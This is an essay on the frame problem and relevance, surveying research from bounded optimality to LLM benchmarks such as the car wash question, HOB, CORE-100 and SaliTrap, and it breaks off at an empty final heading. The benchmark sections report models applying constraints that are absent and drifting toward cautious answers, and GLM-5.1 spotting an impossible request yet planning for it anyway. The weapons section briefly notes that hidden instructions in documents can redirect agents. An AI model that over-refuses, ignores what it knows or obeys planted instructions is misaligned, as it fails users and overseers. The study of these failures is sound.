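Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best computations also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem. An agent could ask whether this choice was worth making, then whether that question was worth asking, and so on. They avoid this regress by evaluating whole programs instead of single decisions. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program could, given the machine it runs on and the environment it works in. The designer then does the time-consuming thinking in advance. They illustrate the approach by showing how to improve the throughput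 of an automated mail-sorting facility.

Their solution works well for sorting mail, because a designer can describe the letters and deadlines beforehand. A household robot's designer, like a script's author, can't foresee every situation.

Dennett's talk describes how evolution or a designer could divide up the world so that an agent has less to think about:

- Some things count as fixed. Human vision seems to assume that parts of moving bodies, such as forearms, are rigid. The assumption is built into the way the system works, so it costs nothing to represent.
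- Some things change but make no direct difference to the creature's welfare, so it ignores the changes.
- Some changes matter and are regular enough to track.
- Some changes matter but are too hard to predict with the effort available. The creature treats them as random and keeps several possibilities open.

The same thing can fall into different categories for different animals. A bird that catches insects in flight tracks each one, while an anteater treats a swarm of ants as a mass of food and doesn't track individual ants.

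Dennett adds two safeguards. The first is something like a coin toss, for when deliberation ends in a tie or gets nowhere. A pedestrian caught in the middle of a crossing may do better to move either way than to stand comparing the two. The second is self-monitoring. Small changes that a creature ignores can add up to a large error, as rounding errors do in a long calculation. If the creature notices that it keeps making the same correction, it can infer that it has been missing something. The coin toss would have got R2D1 moving, though not necessarily in the right direction. Self-monitoring would not have saved R1, because its first error destroyed it.

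Sperber and Wilson think that Hamlet's problem has no general answer for a mind with a single open-ended train of thought. People, however, have several at once, which compete for the brain's resources, and the one with the greatest expected relevance can win. The mind does not have to calculate any values, because it can adjust its effort as results come in. Such a mind would still pursue many useless lines of thought for too long. The proposal removes most of the work of estimating what each line of thought is worth, but R1 still has to think of the bomb before that thought can compete.

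### Reasoning with part of a causal model

Instead of pricing thoughts one at a time, an agent could build a small model of its task and think only about what is in it. Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, ask how small such a model should be. They represent everything a person knows about causes as a large network of variables, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The causal frame problem is to choose which part of this network to use for a given question. The best part, P\*, is the one that minimises:

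KL(P ‖ P\*) + c(P\*)

P is the full model, and c(P\*) is the amount of resources needed to use the smaller model, P\*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far the smaller model's answer to the question is from the full model's. If the available evidence makes a variable uninformative about the answer, the agent should always drop it, because this saves resources without changing the answer.

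One example is a weather forecast. Air pressure is either high or low and stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9. The sky, which is sunny or cloudy, indicates the pressure correctly with probability 0.8. In principle every past day helps predict tomorrow's weather, so the full model is infinite, but the value of older days falls quickly. If each extra day carries a penalty as large as 0.02 bits of accuracy, it is never worth including more than three days, even if the pressure changes more slowly or more quickly.

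In another example, Mary is wearing cycling gloves, and the question is whether she has her bicycle with her. She may be going cycling, or she may have lost her usual gloves. With one set of probabilities, the full model gives a 67% chance that she has the bicycle. A smaller model that leaves out the possibility of lost gloves gives 96%, which is far too high.

Some agents do better with the worse estimate. For example, an agent might guess "bicycle" with the probability its model assigns to that answer. With the full model, it guesses "bicycle" 67% of the time and is right in 56% of cases. With the smaller model, it nearly always guesses "bicycle" and is right in 66%. The advantage comes from this crude way of guessing, since an agent that always chose the more likely answer would say "bicycle" with either model. Still, the example shows that a wrong probability need not lead to a worse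 decision. Across more than seven million settings of the probabilities, leaving out the lost gloves lowered the guessing agent's average score by only 0.024 of the value of a right answer.

Icard and Goodman also try to explain why people tend to forget alternative causes when they predict an effect from one cause, but remember them more often when they reason from an effect back to its cause. In a simple network with two causes, forgetting the alternative adds an average error of 0.357 bits when predicting the effect. When reasoning back to the cause, it adds 0.916 bits if the effect also has a 5% chance of happening by itself, and more if that chance is smaller. People therefore seem to neglect alternatives more often when doing so causes less error.

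The explanation depends on how people turn probabilities into choices. For agents that calculate accurately, neglecting alternatives does more harm in diagnosis, with an average loss of 0.378 against 0.174 in prediction. For agents that guess from a single sample, it does more harm in prediction, with an average loss of 0.198 against 0.044 in diagnosis. Icard and Goodman also cite evidence that people neglect alternatives even when this leads to badly wrong predictions. They suggest that people may adjust their models to the general type of question rather than to each case.

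They acknowledge that their analysis takes a "god's eye" view. They found the best small model by comparing each candidate with the full one, but the agent needs a small model because using the full one takes too much computation.

### What people leave out of a plan

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested whether people simplify a task in this economical way. They call a simplified version of a task a construal. A construal c contains some of the task's causes and effects, and its value is:

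VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

VOR stands for the value of representation. π_c is the best plan under the construal, but U(π_c) measures how well that plan works in the real task. C(c) is the number of causes and effects in the construal. For example, someone who pulls a coffee table across the room without thinking about the couch may back into it, even if the plan would be perfect in a room with no couch.

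In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The formula predicted which obstacles people would notice, and the effect was large by the usual statistical convention. An obstacle is worth including if ignoring it would ruin the plan, but one that doesn't affect the route only adds to the effort of planning, as the colour of the walls did for R1.

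People might simply remember the obstacles they passed, so Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it. They showed 78 people pairs of obstacles and asked which one had been in the maze. The formula predicted how often people were right and how confident they were.

Two control groups did not have to plan. One group of 88 people looked at the same patterns for as long as the original participants had, but did an unrelated task. Another 80 followed a trail of breadcrumbs along the routes that original participants took, and so made the same moves without choosing them. After the researchers allowed for what these two groups remembered, the formula still helped predict what the planners remembered. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until people pointed at them with the mouse. People were more likely to uncover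 the obstacles that the formula favoured, and looked at them for longer.

Ho and colleagues also compared their account with ten other predictors, including distance from the route and several methods of searching for a path, on nine measures of what people noticed or remembered. On every measure, leaving out their own predictor worsened the combined prediction the most or second most.

This is good evidence that people plan with a sensible selection of the facts. Ho and colleagues leave the question of how people find this selection to future research. Their program tried every possible construal and made a complete plan for each. Seven obstacles give 2⁷, or 128, combinations, but 50 would give more than a million billion. Planning once with the whole maze would take far less computation than finding the best simplification this way. The participants also had only seven candidates, which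 in most versions were in plain view, whereas R1 has to pick out the bomb from all the facts it has stored.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the approach to driving. A driver who wants to overtake needs to mentally represent the cars in the passing lane as well as the car ahead, because a plan based only on the car ahead could cause a crash.

### Models that a language model writes on demand

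Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, try to supply the missing step. They note that the two earlier studies say relatively little about how a mind arrives at its small models. In their system, a language model proposes what is relevant, and a separate procedure reasons about it. Given a short story and some questions, the system works as follows:

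1. The language model translates the story's facts and the questions into code, using names for quantities that it has not yet defined.
2. It describes the background knowledge that seems to matter and lists which quantities depend on which. It writes eight versions, scores them and keeps the best.
3. It turns this description into a probabilistic program, which specifies how likely various things are and how they affect one another.
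4. A general-purpose procedure runs the program and calculates the probability of each answer.

The stories concern athletes in tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In one, Kay pulls a shoulder muscle during the first match of a tug-of-war. Nobody had designed a tug-of-war model that included shoulder injuries. The language model wrote a program in which an athlete has a 5% chance of such an injury in any match, and an injured athlete pulls with 70% of their usual strength.

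Wong and colleagues compared the system's answers with those of people in three experiments, which left progressively more for the reader to work out.

| Experiment | Judges | Stories | What the text supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 18 | the relevant factors and how they combine |
| 2 | 80 | 18 | the main factors, without details of how they combine |
| 3 | 20 | 9 | as in experiment 2, plus a new detail such as an injury or an energy drink |

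Each story came with eight questions, such as how strong an athlete was, how much effort they had made in a particular match, and who would win the next one. Judges marked five points on a scale for each answer to show how uncertain they were. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to the language model alone (Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters), with and without written reasoning.

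The full system generally matched people better than the language model did alone. The spread of its answers was about as close to the spread of people's answers as the spreads from two halves of the participants were to each other. Its advantage was greatest in experiment 3, and the two did about equally well on biathlon. The language model alone often gave too much weight to upsets. If a fast runner lost once to a slower one, it could reverse its estimates of both, despite all the earlier results.

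These measure resemblance to people, not accuracy, and the human answers varied a good deal. The system also had trouble with facts about time, such as an injury that affects only later matches, until the researchers gave it an example of how to express the order of events. They did not test reasoning models, which they expected to do better unaided and to write better programs.

The experiments test only part of the relevance problem. The new details in experiment 3 came from 20 other people, whom the researchers had asked for facts that would change a prediction. The researchers discarded all comments from anyone whose own prediction had not shifted as instructed. Each new fact was therefore chosen for its relevance and stated in the text. The system had to work out how a pulled muscle matters, but it did not have to raise the possibility of an injury itself. It did infer some smaller points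 unaided, for example that stronger athletes may also tend to try harder.

Still, this is a real improvement on a formula that needs a list of candidates. The language model proposes a handful of variables from what it has learned, without evaluating all of it. If asked about pulling a wagon out of a room with a bomb in it, it might well include a variable for what else is on the wagon. If it left that variable out, the last step would proceed as usual, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the omission.

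A small model also takes time to use. The calculation was slow, especially with the details added in experiment 3, so the researchers cut the number of samples from 1,000 to 500.

### Reasoning models that think too long or too little

Hamlet's problem of deciding when to stop thinking applies directly to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. Each step takes time and computing power. A model overthinks if it continues when no further step is worth these resources, and underthinks if it stops while a worthwhile step remains.

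An agent can also stop thinking and look. Suppose a coding agent needs to know whether a file exists, considers both answers equally likely, and would waste 50 units of work if it guessed wrong. Guessing would waste 25 units on average. Another round of reasoning takes 2 units and leaves the agent no wiser, so its net value is −2. Listing the folder's contents takes 1 unit and settles the question, so its net value is 24. An agent that keeps reasoning in this case is overthinking, even if every step is sound.

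The length of an agent's reasoning is a poor guide to whether it thought too much or too little. With two bombs in the room, the first check looks like a waste of time but is the start of the best plan. If the bomb had been on a shelf, R1's short deliberation would have looked efficient. To show that an agent overthinks, an evaluator has to find out what it would have done had it stopped earlier, and how much better or worse that would have been.

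Developers can discourage long reasoning by subtracting a small amount from a model's reward for each step during training. The model then learns a habit of stopping at a certain point, so it doesn't have to judge whether each further thought is worthwhile. This is close to Russell and Subramanian's proposal, except that training sets the stopping point instead of the designer. The habit will suit tasks like those in training. If missed side effects rarely reduced the model's reward there, it can learn to make R1's mistake of stopping before it considers them.

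## How language models handle facts left unstated

A neural network stores its knowledge in the strengths of its connections rather than in sentences, so it needs no frame axioms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes connectionism, which uses such networks to explain the mind, as an attempt to do without formal rules of inference and sentence-like representations.

If you tell a language model that an agent painted a red object blue and then moved it to the garden, and ask what colour the object is, the model will almost certainly answer blue. In the text it learned from, things usually keep their colour when people move them, so a model that didn't carry the colour forward would have predicted that text badly. Training therefore adjusted the model's connections until it did, without anyone writing a frame axiom or even the law of inertia. But training doesn't guarantee this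 result, whereas STRIPS copies unchanged facts every time. The models that Wu and Liu tested sometimes altered objects that had nothing to do with the action.

### What attention can and can't weigh

Most language models use a design called the transformer, in which a step called attention determines how much each token draws on the others. It calculates a score for each pair of tokens and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

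weight of token j for token i = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢₖ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the score of token j for token i, and the sum runs over every token k that token i can draw on. The exponential function, exp, makes all the weights positive and gives much more weight to high scores. If, in the sentence "The wagon held a bomb, so the robot left it alone", the scores for "it" are 3 for "wagon", 1 for "bomb" and 0 for "robot", then the weights are about 84%, 11% and 4%, ignoring the other words. So "it" takes most of its information from "wagon".

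This removes part of R2D1's difficulty. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs if each token is paired with itself and every token before it, and a modern chip can score these pairs in parallel. Using knowledge from training adds no search time either, because the model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token however much it has learned.

Attention only distributes weight over what is in the text. If the text omits the decisive fact, the model has to supply it from what it learned in training, and the question may not prompt it to do so even if it learned the fact.

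Some philosophers doubted early on that neural networks would escape the frame problem. In *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) discussed the hope that a network's representations could be intrinsic, meaning roughly that the right constraints are part of their structure. For example, pulling a toy wagon also moves a toy bomb sitting on it, without any rule. They doubted that networks could handle large amounts of complexly structured information this way, because networks spread each item of information over many units. They concluded that the frame problem was no less serious for connectionism than for classical cognitive science.

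Their doubt about scale looks much weaker now that language models can produce valid plans hundreds of steps long. But their doubt about relevance does not depend on scale, and a network-based account still faces the hard versions of the problem that Samuels identifies in *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance*. Even if a network always found the right fact, we would still have to explain how it did so.

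### Planning when every effect is on the page

Researchers usually test planning with tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a descendant of the STRIPS notation. One file defines the kinds of object and the available actions, including each action's conditions and effects. A second file gives the starting state and the goal. In a delivery domain, for example, the action "drive" moves a truck between connected cities and updates its location.

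Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. The largest block-stacking tasks had 477 blocks. The language models had to write a plan without tools, and a separate program checked whether it was valid. Conventional planning programs had 30 minutes for each task. The researchers also made a scrambled version of every task by replacing all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

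| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (standard planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead was uneven. It solved all 45 tasks in one domain, but only 16 in a domain about planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised a scrambled domain from its structure, so memory of similar tasks may have helped. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total after scrambling.

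*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averages about 97% on the older PlanBench tests, whose block-stacking tasks have at most five blocks.

These results show that language models can search for plans and keep track of long sequences of changes. They provide little evidence about whether models can judge relevance, because the files list every effect of every action. If a model can solve a scrambled delivery task without knowing that it involves trucks, the task can't depend on any unstated fact about trucks. A file for R1's problem would list the bomb, along with a rule about what happens to objects on a moving wagon.

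Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test directly whether models can judge relevance. The model acts as a city guide and receives ten facts, including that mimosa is in bloom in a park and that an apartment building could collapse at any moment. It must decide which facts affect the route to a library, then revise the route when a path closes. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 13 models, averaging 53.6 points out of 60. But Oka used a single prompt, ran it five times per model, and had the answers graded by ChatGPT-4o, one of the models tested. The prompt also supplied the facts, so the models only had to sort them.

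### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin asked four AI assistants whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. The question leaves unstated that the car has to be there to be washed. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, where people discussed the frame problem among other explanations.

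The assistants made a mistake close to R1's, overlooking that the car had to come with its owner. Like R1, they already knew enough to avoid it. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-metre version of the question twenty times, and it recommended walking every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 cases.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, cite a follow-up by the company Opper AI in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials. But they point out that even a correct answer is ambiguous, since a model may recommend driving because the car has to be at the car wash or because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to such questions. Asking about walking to the car wash to buy a gift card can distinguish the two, because only a model that has taken the reason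 into account will recommend walking.

Li and colleagues first varied the distance. They used seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the connection strengths, so that researchers can run the models themselves and read off exact probabilities. Their score compares the probabilities of the two answers:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. At a score of 2, "walk" is about seven times as likely as "drive". The researchers calculated the score at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for a trip to the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. For coffee, it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. For the car wash, distance shouldn't matter, so a model that applied the constraint would have a similar negative score at every distance.

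None of the seven behaved like this. In each, the preference for walking to the car wash fell with distance much as it did for coffee, but it started lower. The table shows three of them.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Shortest tested distance favouring "drive", coffee | Same, car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
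| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B takes some account of the car, since it favours walking less strongly for the car wash than for the coffee shop, but it still favours walking to a car wash a kilometre away. GPT-OSS-120B was the only model of the seven to favour driving in the original question. It only weakly favours walking even for coffee, so a small shift towards driving is enough to give the right answer.

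Li and colleagues report correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the two curves, but any two curves that fall with distance will correlate. The stronger evidence is that the car wash curve falls at all. The method forced the models to choose between the two words immediately, so it shows what they were inclined to answer before any written reasoning.

### Constraints of other kinds

The car wash question concerns one sort of hidden constraint, that a thing must be present. To see how widely such failures occur, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), with 500 prompts. Each scenario has a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, and most also have an unstated constraint that overrides it. They sorted the constraints into five families:

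- Presence: an object must be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- Capability: the means can't do the job, such as carrying a sofa on foot.
- Validity: a precondition fails, such as driving on a flat tyre.
- Scope: the place doesn't offer the service, such as tyre repair at an ordinary petrol station.
- Procedure: a necessary step or time window is missing, as when the shop has closed.

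Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times. On the 142 basic scenarios where a constraint applied, they were right 84.2% of the time on average, ranging from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. Presence was by far the hardest family, averaging 61.5%, compared with 81.7% to 93.3% for the others. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on presence and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 31.7%, although it had passed the car wash test. This supports the suspicion that it did not pass that test through a general grasp of such constraints.

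Models were also less accurate when the cue was strong. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, average accuracy was 70.0% with a strong cue, such as a car wash "literally 50 meters from my front door", and 84.3% with a weak one, such as a distance of two miles.

HOB also includes versions without the constraint, on which the models averaged only 73.9%. This suggests that some of their correct answers came from habit. But most of these versions differ from the originals in much more than the constraint, by about ten words on average, which could also have affected the answers.

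### Pairs that differ by one fact

For a cleaner comparison, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, each with two matched versions that differ in length by at most two words. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the sensible choice because the object is no longer too heavy to carry. Five people independently judged each version, and the set includes only scenarios for which at least four agreed on the best action in each version.

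The researchers measured selectivity, which is how far a decision changes when the relevant fact is added or removed:

S = p(A) − p(R)

p(A) is the rate at which a model chooses the action that respects the constraint when the constraint applies, and p(R) is the rate at which it chooses the same action after the constraint has gone. A model that always drives to the car wash has a p(A) of 1, which looks perfect, but its p(R) is also 1, so its selectivity is 0. A model that drives to have the car washed and walks to buy the gift card has a selectivity of 1.

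Ten models answered each version seven times in July 2026, choosing between two labelled options. Rounding accounts for small discrepancies in the table.

| Model | p(A), constraint applies | p(R), constraint absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
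| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so an ordinary test would rank it first. It ranks fourth on selectivity because it often applied constraints that were absent. GPT-5.4 has a higher p(A) than GPT-OSS-120B but a lower selectivity.

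The human figure is inflated because it comes from the same ratings used to select the scenarios, and any scenario on which people disagreed was left out. Even so, the margins of error for the top four models include the human figure, so the best models may be about as selective as people on questions like these.

The car wash failure had almost disappeared in some models. On the 16 presence scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly every time the constraint applied, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 did so 96% of the time. GPT-5.4 was correct 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

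### Why absent constraints cause more errors

All ten models applied constraints that did not exist more often than they missed real ones. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 31% and 8%. Li and colleagues establish this pattern but not its cause.

One possible explanation is that one mistake is worse than the other. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, but walking to have the car washed defeats the purpose of the trip. If training rewards advice that avoids the worse mistake, a model could learn to favour the cautious option when in doubt. The human raters leaned the same way, though less strongly. They chose the cautious action in 9.8% of judgements where the constraint was absent, and missed a real constraint in 3.5%.

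The models may also respond more to the subject of a question than to its details. The two versions of a scenario share nearly all their words. If the models have come to link "car wash" with "drive", perhaps partly because the original question was so widely discussed, they may still answer "drive" when the errand is to buy a gift card. This would explain why over-application was about equally common in all five families, at 19% to 28%.

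A separate grading experiment is consistent with this. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers whose correctness they already knew. Given only the question, the right answer and the response, it graded all 480 correctly. When the instructions also described the constraint from the original version of the question, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to versions without that constraint as wrong. The instructions were misleading, so this isn't direct evidence about how models answer questions, but it shows how readily a model can apply a constraint mentioned to it without checking whether it still holds.

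Adding the missing fact to the question mainly helped the models that had overlooked it. A clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised Llama 4 Scout's rate of correct choices by 16 percentage points, compared with an irrelevant clause about the couch's grey cover. The added fact made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.6, which had overlooked nothing.

### Knowing a fact and failing to use it

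*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on requests that cannot succeed. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 items, each of which hides an impossibility among numbers that a model might try to calculate with. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 metres under water, preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today, and paying with a photograph of banknotes. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and decline to produce a plan that ignores it.

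Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of items. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%. Missing prerequisites, such as the holes in the spoon, were the hardest type for most models, including Claude Opus 4.7, which avoided the trap in 30.3% of those items. They were the easiest type for GPT-5.5, at 52.8%. The models also did worse on items that contained more numbers.

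Wu and colleagues selected the items to cause failures, so these scores do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. They tested each draft item on a strong reasoning model. If it detected the trap, another model rewrote the item to make the trap less obvious. In the final selection, they favoured the items that had caused the worst failures.

Newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 by about ten percentage points, and GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.4 by about four. But DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided only 14.4% of the traps, compared with 23.8% for the older DeepSeek R1, even though it was more selective than R1 on CORE-100. The two tests differ in that the model picks one of two sensible-looking options in CORE-100, while in SaliTrap it has to challenge the request.

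Many failures happened after a model had detected the trap. GLM-5.1 detected the trap but complied with the request in 44.0% of all items, more often than it avoided the trap (27.1%). Wu and colleagues also put its compliance rate after detecting a trap at 86.2%, but their calculation excludes the cases in which it detected the trap and declined.

The researchers then retested four models on cases where the models had noticed a trap and complied anyway. When asked about the fact alone, outside the original task, each model gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time. The models did equally well when told about the trap, but that is weaker evidence because it gives the answer away. In these cases, the models evidently had the knowledge and failed to act on it. The experiment did not cover cases where a model showed no sign of noticing the trap, and some of those failures could come from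 ignorance.

This is a different failure from R1's, because GLM-5.1 often drew the relevant conclusion and then produced a plan that ignored it.

### Whether better instructions help

If a model has the knowledge, the right instruction might be enough to bring it out. Jo tested this on the car wash question with Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each version of the instructions 20 times:

| Instructions | Correct answers |
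|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user and the car | 30% |
| Adviser, plus the STAR method | 85% |
| Adviser, plus STAR and the facts | 95% |
| All of these, plus further background | 100% |

STAR, a job interview technique, has the model write down the situation, task, action and result, in that order. Stating the task worked better than supplying facts. The facts in the third row were all the model needed, including that the car was parked in the driveway, but it still usually recommended walking. In all 17 correct answers under STAR alone, the model described the task as involving the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while in the three wrong answers it described the task as getting the person there.

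The improvement did not hold in a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model answered correctly in all 100 trials with the short STAR prompt. When Jo placed the same STAR instructions in a prompt of more than 60 lines from an interview-coaching product, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

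Jo blames instructions in the long prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", that push the model to answer before it reasons. In one separate trial the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the STAR steps, identified that the car had to be there, and finally recommended driving. Jo also suggests that the many instructions compete for the model's attention, but did not test this. The model ran with its built-in reasoning mode off, and turning it on might have changed the results.

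Both studies used a single question to which the right answer was always "drive", so their results don't show whether STAR made the model more selective or just more inclined to answer "drive". Wu and colleagues' prompting results have a similar weakness. Asking two models to check whether a task was feasible raised their SaliTrap scores substantially, but every item contained a trap, so a model that had become more likely to report a problem with any task would also have scored higher.

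Li and colleagues tested three prompts on both versions of the CORE-100 scenarios, using GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1. The prompts told the models to think step by step, to list the conditions their goal required, or to break the goal into steps and resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt gave a statistically reliable gain in selectivity. Breaking down the goal, the instruction closest to STAR's task step, raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04. It lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 0.06, but that drop was not statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons.

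The models already missed few constraints, which limited how much any prompt could help. But GPT-5.4 still missed 8.4% of the constraints that applied, all of them in presence scenarios. Listing conditions lowered that rate by less than half a percentage point and made the model apply absent constraints more often, by about five points. The same prompt had seemed to work well on HOB, where it raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%.

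Llama 4 Scout's overall score on HOB also rose with this prompt, from 51.2% to 57.8%, but the whole gain came from versions without a constraint. On versions with a constraint, which the prompt was meant to help with, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

In a fourth prompt, the models had to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable and check whether their answer would still work. DeepSeek R1 identified nearly the same number of real constraints as before, but it applied constraints that weren't present 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53.

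## What the two problems mean for trusting autonomous systems

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to walk to the car wash can ignore its advice. An autonomous agent acts on its own conclusions, so whoever deploys it has to decide in advance how far to rely on it. Because of the frame problem, the agent may overlook a fact it needs. Cognitive wheels add a second risk, since a machine that usually succeeds at the things people can do may still fail in cases where no person would.

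### Weapons too complex to secure

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could fight more ethically than soldiers, who get tired, panic or disobey orders. His design includes an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed use of force against the laws of war and the mission's rules. The robot fires only if the evidence meets every condition.

Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, argues that such robots would be too dangerous to deploy even if they worked:

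1. To obey the laws of war, a weapon must pick out the consequences of an attack that matter. Its software therefore has to solve the frame problem, at least approximately, and also recognise what is around it.
2. Software that can do this will be enormously complex.
3. Complex software tends to have more bugs, and attackers can use some bugs to take control.
4. Hijacked weapons would do much more harm than soldiers who break the rules.
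5. The promise of better conduct therefore doesn't justify deploying these weapons.

He supports the first premise with one of Arkin's own examples. A drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south, and the governor determines whether an attack is permissible. The example assumes that the drone can identify these things and work out what a strike would do to them. The governor would sit idle like R1D1 if it deduced every consequence, but would act rashly, as R1 did, if it skipped the deduction.

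An army could protect an autonomous weapon by cutting off all communication with it. Klincewicz accepts that this would make hijacking very difficult, but he thinks it would limit the weapon to stable settings such as open desert or water. It would also leave nobody clearly responsible if the weapon killed innocent people.

The fourth premise is the easiest to challenge, and Klincewicz concedes in a note that it needs a more rigorous defence. Suppose soldiers who break the rules kill 20 civilians a year, while robots would kill none unless hijacked, and a hijacking would kill 1,000. The robots are then safer unless the chance of a hijacking is above 2% a year. Klincewicz says deployed weapons "will be hacked", and cites militants in Iraq who recorded the camera feeds of Predator drones. But watching a drone's video is much easier than taking control of its weapons.

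The second premise is also dated. Klincewicz expected many search algorithms, each designed for one kind of mission, and did not explicitly consider machine learning. A language model has much of the common sense he had in mind, but stores it in connection strengths rather than in code, so this knowledge need not add many bugs of the usual kind. However, instructions hidden in a document can redirect an agent even if its code has no bugs, so Klincewicz's worry about hijacking still applies, though for a different reason.

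### A robot with the right rule

Briggs (2012), in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, looks at what happens before a robot applies its moral rules. He gives an imaginary robot, M1, a single rule that is too simple to misjudge: do not knock down a tower of soda cans that belongs to someone other than your operator. M1 refuses an order to knock down a red tower that belongs to someone else. But if the operator steers M1 in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, M1 drives into it, because nobody gave it the means to infer that going straight would knock the tower down.

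The designers can add that inference, but then the red tower might be hidden behind another tower, or a neighbouring tower might fall on it. An operator can also lie. Briggs's next robot, GI-1 (for "gullible idiot"), believes whatever it hears, so the operator tells it that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is green. GI-2 trusts its sensors, so the operator says that the owner has given the tower away. A third version stops believing anyone who gives it an unethical order. Nobody can trick it, but it becomes useless to people who have forgotten which tower is which.

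Briggs argues that a robot can apply a perfect rule without error and still do what the rule forbids. The robot applies the rule to a description of the situation, which it builds from what it perceives, infers and hears from people. Each of these sources can omit a fact or get it wrong.

The best reply is that the robot could check with its operator. In a dialogue Briggs suggests, the operator tells the robot to go straight, the robot answers that this would knock down the red tower, and the operator apologises. This takes care of honest mistakes, but it doesn't stop a determined liar, and it works only if the robot has foreseen the crash. People have the same weaknesses, and we still trust them with many tasks. The argument shows that good rules don't guarantee good conduct, but it doesn't show that we shouldn't use such robots. Briggs thinks nothing in principle prevents a solution.

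### Who answers for what the agent misses

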